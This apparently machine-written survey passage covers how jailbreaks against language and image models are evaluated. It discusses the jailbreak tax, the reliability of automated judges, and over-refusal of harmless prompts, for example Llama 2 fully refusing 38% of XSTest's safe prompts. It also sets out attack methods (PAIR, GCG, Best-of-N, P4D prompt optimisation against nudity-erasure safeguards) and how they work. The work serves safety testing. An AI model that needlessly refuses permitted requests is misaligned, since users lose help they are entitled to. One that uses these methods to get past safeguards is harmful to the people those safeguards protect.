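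They responded with a benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts, at least 50 in each of six categories. The major providers prohibited all of this content and their models refused it, but each prompt had an answer that a person with internet access could write and check within an hour. A language model grades each response by this formula:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

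*Refused* is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models worse at answering. A low score from a safety-trained model can't show this, because the model may have refused rather than lost ability. The team therefore tested 37 jailbreaks on all 313 prompts with Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B that its makers had trained not to refuse. If Dolphin complies regardless of the wording, any difference in its scores between jailbreaks must come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that most often overcame refusals in three safety-trained models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when the team applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions.

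The Dolphin result depends on Dolphin never refusing, which an "uncensored" label doesn't guarantee. Dolphin is also not closely related to the three safety-trained models, so damage to its answers is only indirect evidence about theirs. A language model still graded the forbidden answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the grading problem by using questions with known answers. They took harmless questions in biology and mathematics and made models refuse them, so that they could jailbreak the models and check the answers against the key. They did this in three ways:

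- They put an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, telling the model not to answer questions on the topic. The attacks could not alter this instruction.
- They fine-tuned the model on refusals for that topic.
- They reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the refusals that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had. They called the result EvilMath. Strange wording alone might confuse a model, so they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Claude solved that version.

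The original model, or Claude's performance on the unicorn version, serves as the unrestricted baseline. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the baseline's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{baseline accuracy} - \text{accuracy of jailbroken answers}}{\text{baseline accuracy}}$$

The accuracy of jailbroken answers excludes refusals, so the jailbreak tax measures the quality of the answers a jailbreak gets but not how often it gets one.

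PAIR caused the largest loss of accuracy, 91%, on school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B. In this attack, another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The original model solved 93.9% of the problems, so the loss left it with about 8% accuracy. PAIR also removed more than 80% of the accuracy on the hardest competition problems. On EvilMath, PAIR and a related attack called TAP got answers from Claude in over 99% of cases, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

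The refusal training didn't cause these losses. When Nikolić and colleagues countered the system-prompt instruction with an opposite one, the model regained its full accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example dialogues, also preserved most of the accuracy, though in one setting it got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across the attacks, the success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost.

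A tester with an unrestricted version can apply the same reasoning to requests that are actually prohibited, if a judge can recognise a useful answer. This takes three runs, including one that gives the unrestricted version the request as modified by the attack.

| Unrestricted version, plain request | Unrestricted version, attacked request | Safeguarded version, attacked request | Likely explanation |
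|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | Useless | Useless | The model lacks the ability, so the safeguard had nothing to block |
| Useful | Useless | Useless | The attack spoils the answer |
| Useful | Useful | Refusal | The safeguard worked |
| Useful | Useful | Useless | The safeguard weakened the answer, or general damage from safety training did |
| Useful | Useful | Useful | The safeguard failed |

It would be risky to assume that jailbroken answers will be bad. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by similar amounts in Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports smaller losses in more capable models. It covers 28 jailbreaks, five biology benchmarks and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. At its highest thinking effort, Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under nearly all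 the attacks. The questions were harmless and the models came from one company, so the size of the effect on harmful questions or other companies' models is uncertain. Even so, a developer of a current model has little basis for arguing that a jailbreak would make the model too incompetent to be dangerous.

### How far the result depends on the judge

Most prohibited content has no answer key, so testers rely on automatic judges. Simple judges can be badly wrong. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the median ratings with nine automatic methods. One method, which counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. The team's own two judges and the classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, were off by less than 0.03 on average.

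Low average error doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of prohibited outputs that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if, say, it catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable outputs, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

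A judge's error rate is likely to differ between a safeguarded model and its unrestricted counterpart, because safety training changes a model's style as well as its willingness to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Testers should check the judge separately on each version's outputs.

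*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of automated judges. People labelled 6,642 outputs that attacks had elicited from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four widely used judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement between them does not guarantee a correct label.

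The researchers labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right, so these figures don't describe how judges perform on outputs in general. They also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT scores are higher for answers with useful detail. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different definitions. The finding about false alarms matters more for attack testing. The Best-of-N attack generates thousands of answers and keeps the one a judge rates as most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

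Two studies from late 2026 applied different judges to the same attacks. One of them, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. Refusal-phrase matching gave it a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody has checked that language-model judge against human labels, but these answers show that its figure is closer to the truth in this case.

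In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attack testing and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight judges label 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to GCG, an attack that searches for tokens to append to a request so that the model starts to comply. All eight agreed on 928 of the responses. The 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator considered successful attacks.

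Those few responses were enough to reverse the comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The annotator found similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, although that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, in part because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

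Wan and colleagues also tested refusal ablation on both models. All eight judges rated it far more successful than GCG, so large differences show up whichever judge is used. But the success rates the judges gave for the ablated Llama 3 ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%, or about 342 to 505 of the 520 requests. A tester who used the ablated model to choose which requests to include in a conditional failure rate would get a very different set depending on the judge.

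One person labelled all 1,040 responses, so the human labels also reflect just one person's judgement. The criterion varied by type of request. A response about weapons or hacking counted as a failure if it offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if the text could cause harm, so an obvious joke didn't count. Others could reasonably choose different criteria, which is why Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state theirs and check the judge against a small labelled sample.

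### A worked example with 100 requests

In a hypothetical test, a tester applies an attack to each of 100 requests, sends them to both versions of a model and gets one answer per request from each version. The safeguarded version refuses 50 requests, gives useless answers to 30 and gives prohibited answers to 20. The unrestricted version gives prohibited answers to 70, including 18 of the 20 that received prohibited answers from the safeguarded version.

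Matching refusal phrases would give an attack success rate of 50%, because it counts the 30 useless answers as successes. The true rate is 20%. The conditional failure rate is 18 in 70, or 26%. Suppose 18 of the 30 requests that got useless answers from the safeguarded version also got useless answers from the unrestricted version. The tester can't credit the safeguard for the safeguarded version's useless answers to those 18 requests. On the other 12, the unrestricted version gave a prohibited answer to the same attacked wording, so the safeguard or damage from the safety training probably made the safeguarded version's answers useless.

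Now suppose that the tester relies on a judge that catches 90% of prohibited answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, with independent errors on the two versions. The expected counts are:

| Which version produces prohibited content | True count | Expected count from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 19.7 |
| Unrestricted only | 52 | 46.3 |
| Safeguarded only | 2 | 6.3 |
| Neither | 28 | 27.7 |

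The success rate rises from 20% to 26%, and the conditional rate from 26% to 30%. The count of target-only failures triples, which is the largest relative error. Only about 1.6 of the expected 6.3 are real, so a tester looking for weaknesses that the safeguard introduced would spend most of the time on the judge's mistakes. Testers should check these failures by hand before trying to explain them.

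If the tester has measured the judge's error rates on a labelled sample, they can estimate the true success rate by solving the formula above for it, which gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. This corrects the total but doesn't show which of the 26 flagged answers were flagged wrongly.

Repeated sampling makes false alarms much more damaging. Suppose the 20 failing requests fail every time, the other 80 never do, and the tester draws ten answers per request from the safeguarded version, counting a success if the judge flags any of them. Each of the 80 then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one false alarm, which adds about 52 false successes. The reported rate rises to 72%, although the true rate is still 20%. Real judges tend to repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

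Repeated sampling also finds real failures that a single answer misses. If each of the 80 requests had a 2% chance of a prohibited answer on every attempt, about 15 of them would produce at least one in ten attempts. Nguyen and colleagues saw both effects when they sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100, the success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 50% when judged by the StrongREJECT instructions, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

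The number of attempts must match in any comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. Similarly, if the safeguarded model gets ten attempts and the unrestricted one gets a single attempt, some of the target-only failures will come from the extra attempts alone.

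### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Refusing harmless requests, called *over-refusal*, is the opposite error to a safety failure, and tests for prohibited content can't detect it. The four-way comparison groups needless refusals with ordinary helpful answers, because in both cases neither version produced anything prohibited. To detect over-refusal, testers have to include harmless requests in the test set and record refusals separately.

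XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark used in the earlier comparison of refusals in Arabic, serves this purpose. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. People sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Some partial refusals object to "killing time" at an airport but then suggest ways to pass the time, and a search for refusal phrases would misclassify them.

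With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 16%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe ones. These models are old, but the trade-off explains why the rates of needless refusal and unsafe compliance should be reported together. As in the Arabic comparison, an unrestricted version helps show which needless refusals the safeguard causes.

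Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming*, search for over-refusal and under-refusal at once. They compare the model's refusals with the labels from an outside safety classifier and call the disagreement a *refusal gap*. Over-refusal means the model refuses a prompt that the classifier labels safe, and under-refusal means it accepts one labeled unsafe. They detect refusals from the model's internal activations instead of searching for phrases. They then train another language model to write prompts that widen the gap, giving more weight to whichever error is rarer in the current batch.

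Like DeepXplore, this approach searches for disagreements, here between a model and its judge, and it is again unclear which side is wrong. The classifier scores only the prompt, so a harmless answer to an alarming question counts as under-refusal. Running an unrestricted version on the same prompts and judging its answers would help separate requests that lead to harmful content from requests that only sound dangerous.

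## Image models: matching the unrestricted model's noise predictions

Most prompts don't come close to defeating a safeguard, so a tester needs a way to find ones that do before a judge is useful. Prompting4Debugging (P4D), by Chin and colleagues, uses the unrestricted model to guide this search. It starts with a prompt that the safeguard handles and looks for new wording that makes the safeguarded model produce roughly the image that the unrestricted model produced from the original prompt. The method requires white-box access to both models, which Chin and colleagues considered acceptable because they built it for developers testing their own systems.

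### The search, step by step

For each starting prompt $P$, the procedure has three steps:

1. The unrestricted model draws a picture $x$ from $P$. The picture contains the prohibited content.
2. The model's encoder compresses $x$ into a latent $z$, and the program adds random noise to it. The result is $z_t$, where $t$ sets how far the noising has gone.
3. Both models predict the noise in $z_t$. The unrestricted model receives $P$ and the safeguarded model receives a candidate prompt $P^*$. The program adjusts $P^*$ to bring the two predictions closer together, and repeats.

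The quantity that the program reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \epsilon(z_t, W(P), t) - \epsilon'(z_t, P^*_{\text{disc}}, t) \right\|_2^2$$

$\epsilon$ is the unrestricted model's noise prediction and $\epsilon'$ is the safeguarded model's. $W$ is the text encoder, which turns a prompt into a list of vectors called embeddings, and $P^*_{\text{disc}}$ is the list of embeddings for the candidate prompt. The notation $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ means the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two predictions. The weights of both models stay fixed, and only the candidate prompt changes.

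Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a prompt consists of whole tokens and there is nothing halfway between two of them. P4D gets round this with a technique from PEZ, an earlier method for finding prompts. The program keeps two copies of the candidate. The continuous copy, $P^*_{\text{cont}}$, is a list of vectors that can take any values. The discrete copy, $P^*_{\text{disc}}$, replaces each of those vectors with the nearest embedding of a real token. The safeguarded model sees only the discrete copy, but the program applies the resulting gradient to the continuous one:

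$$P^*_{\text{cont}} \leftarrow P^*_{\text{cont}} - \gamma\, \nabla_{P^*_{\text{disc}}} \mathcal{L}$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. Suppose that embeddings had only one dimension, with one token at 0 and another at 1, and that the continuous copy starts at 0.3. The model sees the token at 0. If the gradient favours higher values and each step adds 0.05, nothing visible happens for four steps, and at the fifth the copy reaches 0.55 and the model sees the token at 1. The final tokens decode into text that anyone could type.

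Chin and colleagues tested two variants. *P4D-N* discards the original prompt and starts from $N = 16$ random tokens, all adjustable. *P4D-K* keeps the original prompt and inserts an adjustable token after every $K = 3$ of its tokens, so longer prompts get more adjustable tokens. The resulting prompts are easier to read than P4D-N's because they still contain the original text.

Each search ran for 3,000 updates. Every 50 updates, the program generated a picture from the current candidate and measured its similarity to the original picture $x$. It kept the candidate whose picture was most similar, without using a nudity detector. One prompt took 20 to 30 minutes on two graphics processors, so running one variant on the 361 nudity prompts for the erased model would take five to eight days.

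### Why matching the noise should match the picture

If two models begin a generation step with the same latent and subtract the same predicted noise, they end the step with the same latent. If their predictions matched at every step, their final latents would be identical, and the decoder would turn them into identical images.

P4D matches the unrestricted model's noise predictions only approximately, on latents made by adding noise to a finished picture. When the safeguarded model generates an image, it starts from pure noise, and each step builds on the previous one. An early difference can lead to latents unlike any used in the search, and small errors can build up over the 25 steps that Chin and colleagues ran.

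Guidance can also enlarge a mismatch. The objective as written compares predictions made with text, but generation combines these with predictions made without text. The guidance formula can be rearranged as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \alpha\,\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - (\alpha - 1)\,\epsilon(z_t, t)$$

Suppose that the two models' predictions with text match exactly but their predictions without text differ by $\delta$. With $\alpha = 7.5$, the default in these experiments, the guided predictions then differ by $6.5\,\delta$. This could matter for erased models in particular. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity most effectively by retraining the layers that do not read the prompt directly, and such changes can also alter the model's predictions without a prompt.

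The squared error also weights every part of the latent equally. A prompt that reproduces the room, lighting and pose but adds clothes could have a lower error than one that produces a nude in a different room, although only the second is a safety failure. For the same reason, a search can succeed without a close match. The error only guides the search, and the judge decides whether the result counts as a safety failure.

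The pictures P4D produced from the erased model resembled the originals. Their average cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.74, where 1 means that an image-comparison model's embeddings of the two pictures point in the same direction. Pictures from random tokens scored 0.40, and pictures from the original prompts with their words shuffled scored 0.66.

### The safeguards under test

Chin and colleagues tested ESD, the erasure method that changes the model's weights, and two kinds of safeguard that act during generation.

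Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a safeguard that adds a third noise prediction at each step. The model predicts the noise without text, with the user's prompt $c$, and with a written list $S$ of 20 unwanted things, from hate and violence to nudity and weapons. The program combines them as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t) - \gamma_S], \qquad \gamma_S = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t, S, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)]$$

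The term $\gamma_S$ cancels the part of the prompt's influence that points towards the list. Its weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. A threshold sets the weight to zero where the prompt does not seem to lead towards unwanted content, and a cap limits it elsewhere to prevent visual artefacts. The safeguard can also start a few steps late to preserve the overall composition, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG are two of the preset strengths.

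A negative prompt is simpler and uses no threshold. In the ordinary guidance formula, the program replaces the noise prediction made without text with one made from a list of unwanted things, so guidance pushes the picture away from them.

The nudity prompts were the filtered sets described earlier, drawn from Schramowski and colleagues' benchmark of prompts written by real users. The researchers used the same three-image NudeNet check to determine whether each new prompt had defeated the safeguard, and people then reviewed the flagged images.

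### Results for nudity

The table gives the share of prompts for which each method found wording that defeated the safeguard. The "random" rows show results for the same layouts as the two P4D variants, but without the optimisation. "Soft prompting" optimises the continuous vectors without converting them to real tokens.

| Method | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
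| Random-N (16 random tokens) | 0.95% | 8.21% | 10.55% | 2.64% |
| Random-K (random insertions) | 14.13% | 22.94% | 23.12% | 18.24% |
| Shuffled words | 11.36% | 27.74% | 21.96% | 11.44% |
| Soft prompting-N | 13.32% | 25.00% | 33.33% | 20.13% |
| Soft prompting-K | 27.68% | 33.55% | 30.39% | 21.79% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |
| P4D-K | 47.19% | 38.69% | 37.84% | 20.36% |
| Either P4D variant (union) | 66.58% | 52.66% | 55.29% | 40.98% |

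P4D-N defeated ESD on about half of the prompts, while 16 random tokens defeated it on fewer than 1%. Random tokens are a weak baseline because they usually don't preserve the original prompt's subject. Random insertions are a fairer baseline for P4D-K. They defeated ESD on 14% of prompts without any search, and P4D-K succeeded at more than three times that rate.

Against the negative prompt, P4D-K succeeded on 20.4% of prompts and random insertions on 18.2%, a difference of about four prompts in 209. Soft prompting-K did slightly better than P4D-K. Against SLD-MAX, soft prompting-K clearly beat P4D-N, and so did shuffling the words, which takes almost no computation. The pattern was similar for objects. When the erased concept was cars, soft prompting-K succeeded on 41.5% of prompts, P4D-N on 40.4% and P4D-K on 34.9%.

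The union row has much higher rates than any other, but it gives P4D two attempts at each prompt and every competitor one. The published rates allow a rough correction. The union of the two kinds of soft prompting can be no higher than the sum of their rates, which it would reach only if they never succeeded on the same prompt. For ESD that sum is 41.0%, lower than either P4D variant achieved alone, so P4D's advantage there doesn't depend on the extra attempt. For SLD-MAX, SLD-STRONG and the negative prompt, the sums are 58.6%, 63.7% and 41.9%, all above P4D's union. The real unions would be lower because of overlap, but these rates don't show that P4D would win an equal contest against these three guidance-based safeguards.

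P4D's two variants both succeeded on about 31% of the ESD prompts (the sum of their success rates minus the rate for their union), more than the 24% expected if their successes were unrelated. Some prompts were evidently easier to turn into failures than others. Against the negative prompt, both succeeded on only about 5%, as expected if their successes were unrelated. A third or fourth search would probably have found many more failures there, so the 41% rate depends more on the effort spent than on how many of these prompts could be made to fail.

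Soft prompting probably did poorly on ESD because of how its search ran. Every list of real tokens is also a list of vectors, so soft prompting can in principle reach anything that P4D can, and much else. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes continuous embeddings as a larger and more flexible search space for recovering erased concepts. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) had already used them successfully, by teaching an erased model a new "word" from example pictures of the missing concept. But a vector that need not match a real token can fit the noise in one picture at one noise level without representing anything the model can draw from scratch. Restricting the search to real tokens may prevent this overfitting.

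Two further checks make it unlikely that most of P4D's successes were accidents. People who reviewed the flagged images from ESD rejected as false alarms 6.7% of those from P4D-N and 4.8% of those from P4D-K, but 31% of those from 16 random tokens. If P4D-N's failure rate on ESD still includes its false alarms, removing a proportionate share would lower it only to about 47%. Chin and colleagues also tried each successful prompt with ten new random seeds. Prompts that P4D-N had found for ESD produced nudity with an average of 7.4 of the ten seeds, and those for SLD-STRONG with 9.8.

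The prompts are often incoherent, and some contain sensitive words related to the target. A product that screened the text of requests might catch some of them before they reached the image model. Chin and colleagues argue that a failure counts however odd the prompt is, which is reasonable for a developer testing the image model alone. But the odd prompts make the rates a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

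### Searches that use only one of the models

Chin and colleagues attribute P4D's success to using information from both models. To test this, they adapted three existing methods that each use information from only one of the two.

Textual Inversion learns a single new embedding from three of the unrestricted model's nude pictures. The tester puts that embedding into a short sentence and gives it to the safeguarded model. The original form of PEZ uses CLIP, a model that places text and images in a common space, to find real tokens whose meaning is closest to one of the unrestricted model's pictures. Unlike these two methods, the third, PEZ prompt inversion, uses the safeguarded model during its search. It adds known noise $\eta$ to the picture's latent and looks for tokens that make the safeguarded model predict $\eta$.

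| Search | Information used | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | Unrestricted model | 11.91% | 13.73% | 35.71% | 8.13% |
| PEZ, original | Unrestricted model | 12.47% | 24.51% | 28.57% | 20.57% |
| PEZ prompt inversion | Safeguarded model | 26.59% | 22.06% | 22.32% | 12.44% |
| P4D-N | Both | 50.65% | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |

The last two rows make the most useful comparison, because the methods are so alike. Both start from a picture that the unrestricted model drew, so prompt inversion is a one-model search only in its second half. Both then look for real tokens by the same projection technique. The main difference is the target. Prompt inversion aims at the true noise $\eta$, and P4D at the unrestricted model's prediction of it. The error that prompt inversion tries to remove has two parts:

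$$\eta - \epsilon' = (\epsilon - \epsilon') + (\eta - \epsilon)$$

P4D minimizes only the first bracket, the disagreement between the models. The second bracket is the unrestricted model's own error in predicting the noise from the original prompt, which depends on accidental details of that one picture. A search that targets $\eta$ may use some of its few tokens to match those details. This would explain why changing the target nearly doubled the failure rate on ESD, although the experiment doesn't test the explanation.

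The case for using both models is weaker elsewhere. P4D-N beat prompt inversion by less than four percentage points on SLD-MAX, and Textual Inversion, which doesn't use the safeguarded model, did slightly better than P4D-N on SLD-STRONG. P4D-K and the union beat all three methods on both SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG, but P4D-K, unlike them, also starts with the original prompt.

Chin and colleagues also compared P4D-N with Advprompt, a black-box method, giving each ten attempts per safeguard. Against ESD, P4D-N succeeded nine times and Advprompt once. Against the negative prompt, P4D-N succeeded three times and Advprompt four. Advprompt took three to five hours per prompt. The gap on ESD is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten attempts are too few to show which method is better against the negative prompt.

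### Information obfuscation

The lower rates for SLD and the negative prompt could mean that these safeguards leave fewer failures, or that they make failures harder for this search to find. Chin and colleagues separated the two possibilities by using a developer's ability to switch such a safeguard off. They call this kind of safeguard a text filter, although it works on the noise predictions and doesn't screen the prompt for banned words.

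In the main experiment, the filter was on throughout. The program applied the safety guidance to the predicted noise before it computed the error, so the search had to account for the filter's effect. In the second experiment, the team switched the filter off during the search and back on to test the resulting prompts.

| Safeguard | P4D-N, filter on during search | P4D-N, filter off | P4D-K, filter on during search | P4D-K, filter off |
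|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-MAX | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-STRONG | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

All six rates rose. Both experiments used the same final test, with the filter on, so the safeguards were equally strong in each. The additional failures already existed, but the first search had missed them. Chin and colleagues call this *information obfuscation* and compare it to a known problem in image classification, where some defences seemed robust only because they gave attackers misleading gradients.

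Three of the six increases are too large to attribute to chance: P4D-N on both SLD settings and P4D-K on the negative prompt. The other three are small. For example, P4D-K's increase on SLD-MAX is equivalent to about one prompt in 204.

Chin and colleagues suggest that the filter narrows the range of prompts the search can explore. The formula for Safe Latent Diffusion suggests that the filter subtracts more of a candidate prompt's influence as the prompt moves towards nudity, so the error may hardly fall even though the candidate has improved. With the filter off, every move towards the original picture lowers the error. Some of the resulting prompts still get past the filter, perhaps because their wording produces the picture in a way that the threshold or the list of unwanted things doesn't cover.

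Switching the filter off also changes what the search compares. Safe Latent Diffusion without its filter is the unrestricted model, so the noise error measures the difference between one model's predictions for two prompts, and the original prompt would have an error of zero. P4D-N, which starts from random tokens, becomes a search for another way to describe the same picture. P4D-K already contains the original prompt, so its inserted tokens need only avoid changing the model's predictions, which may be why it gained so little on the two SLD settings. P4D-N's best results on Safe Latent Diffusion therefore came from a search that used no information from the safeguard, which counts against the claim that P4D works because it combines information from both models. The negative-prompt system ran on Stable Diffusion 2.0, so its search still compared two distinct models with the filter off.

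Turning off SLD-STRONG's filter during the search raised P4D-N's success rate against it from 34.03% to 50.25%, nearly the same as the 50.65% against ESD. ESD's safeguard can't be turned off this way because it is in the model's weights, so the search always runs with it active.

A search run with the filter on can underestimate the failures that remain after a repair. As a simple defence, Chin and colleagues added the prompts that P4D had found to the negative prompt and ran the search again. With the filter on during the search, the share of prompts for which P4D-K found a failure fell from 20.36% to 10.05%. With the filter off, it fell from 32.46% to 23.44%. A developer who used only the first search would conclude that about one prompt in ten was still open to attack, when the other search could still find failures for nearly one in four, more than the first search had found before the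 repair.

When developers can switch a safeguard off, they should search for failures with it both on and off, but always test the results with it on. A low failure rate from a search with the safeguard on is weak evidence of safety unless a search with it off also leads to a low rate in that test.

### Newer safeguards under the same attack

Developers of erasure methods now use P4D as a standard test. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it against eleven methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including their own. ESD failed on 87.94% of prompts. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts, failed on 80.14%. STEREO, which alternates between finding such prompts and erasing the concept again, failed on 45.77%. SalUn and AEGIS had the lowest failure rates, at 19.86% and 12.06%.

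ESD's rate is much higher here than in the original study, although the search had 40 rounds instead of 3,000. The tests also differed in other ways, so the two figures can't show whether the attack has improved. Li and colleagues placed five adjustable tokens in front of the complete original prompt. In a related test they ran, ESD failed on about 20% of prompts before any attack, whereas Chin and colleagues had removed such prompts.

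SalUn's low rate came with a large loss of image quality. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, was 33.6, compared with 16.7 for the original model and 17.4 for AEGIS. AEGIS trains the model against prompts found by reducing the same squared difference between noise predictions that P4D reduces. Its low rate therefore shows that the training worked against this kind of search, but does not show that the concept was removed.

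Different attacks can give very different failure rates for the same safeguard, so a developer who runs only one may think a model safer than it is. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that AdvUnlearn failed in only 3.40% of cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, a later attack that also looks for text prompts, but in 66.31% under an attack that learns continuous embeddings. Li and colleagues found AdvUnlearn much weaker against text prompts, possibly because they applied every method to the noise-predicting network. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for its own method, which failed in 83% of cases under UnlearnDiffAtk and 20% under the embedding attack.

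Some studies reuse old P4D prompts instead of running a new search. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of safeguarded models on a fixed set of 151 P4D-N prompts. A vision-language model labelled the pictures, and on sexual content it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. It labelled 74.2% of pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 as full violations, compared with 31.1% from ESD and 25.8% from SLD-MAX.

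Their labels also reveal a weakness in yes-or-no detectors like the one in the original P4D study. An erasure method called RECE produced full violations in only 1.3% of pictures, but another 28.5% no longer showed anything relevant to the prompt, such as a recognisable person. Kil and colleagues found that detectors often count these collapsed images as safe. P4D's failure rate has the same problem because it records only whether the detector flagged something, so a safeguard can score well by producing images unrelated to the prompt.

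With the new safeguard that Kil and colleagues propose, 2.6% of the 151 old prompts produced full violations and none produced irrelevant pictures. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, the safeguard works during generation. It activates when the predicted noise points far enough towards an unwanted concept, then steers separate regions of the picture towards safe alternatives. The prompts came from searches against older safeguards, so the low rate is weak evidence of what a search aimed at the new one would find. The filter-off experiment suggests that such a search is worth running with the safeguard off as well as on.

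## How much the unrestricted image model adds to the search

P4D runs both models at every update, which takes time and requires a suitable unrestricted model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, argued that the search doesn't need the unrestricted model, because the safeguarded model's noise predictions show how well a prompt fits a prohibited picture. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, appeared at about the same time as P4D. It needs white-box access to the safeguarded model and one picture of the content the safeguard should block.

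### Using the safeguarded model as a classifier

A diffusion model can label pictures as well as draw them. The program adds noise to a picture, has the model predict that noise with several captions in turn, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. Write $x_t$ for the noisy latent of a picture $x$, $\eta$ for the noise that the program added, and $\epsilon'$ for the safeguarded model's prediction. The average error for a caption $c$ is

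$$D(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\|\eta - \epsilon'(x_t, c, t)\|_2^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}$ means the average over noise levels and random noise.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that caption $c_i$ belongs to the picture:

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the terms $p(c_i)$ and $p(c_j)$ cancel. A diffusion model doesn't compute $p(x \mid c)$ directly, but a smaller denoising error goes with a higher likelihood, and the usual approximation treats $p(x \mid c)$ as proportional to $e^{-D(c)}$. Substituting this gives

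$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-D(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-D(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{D(c_i) - D(c_j)}}$$

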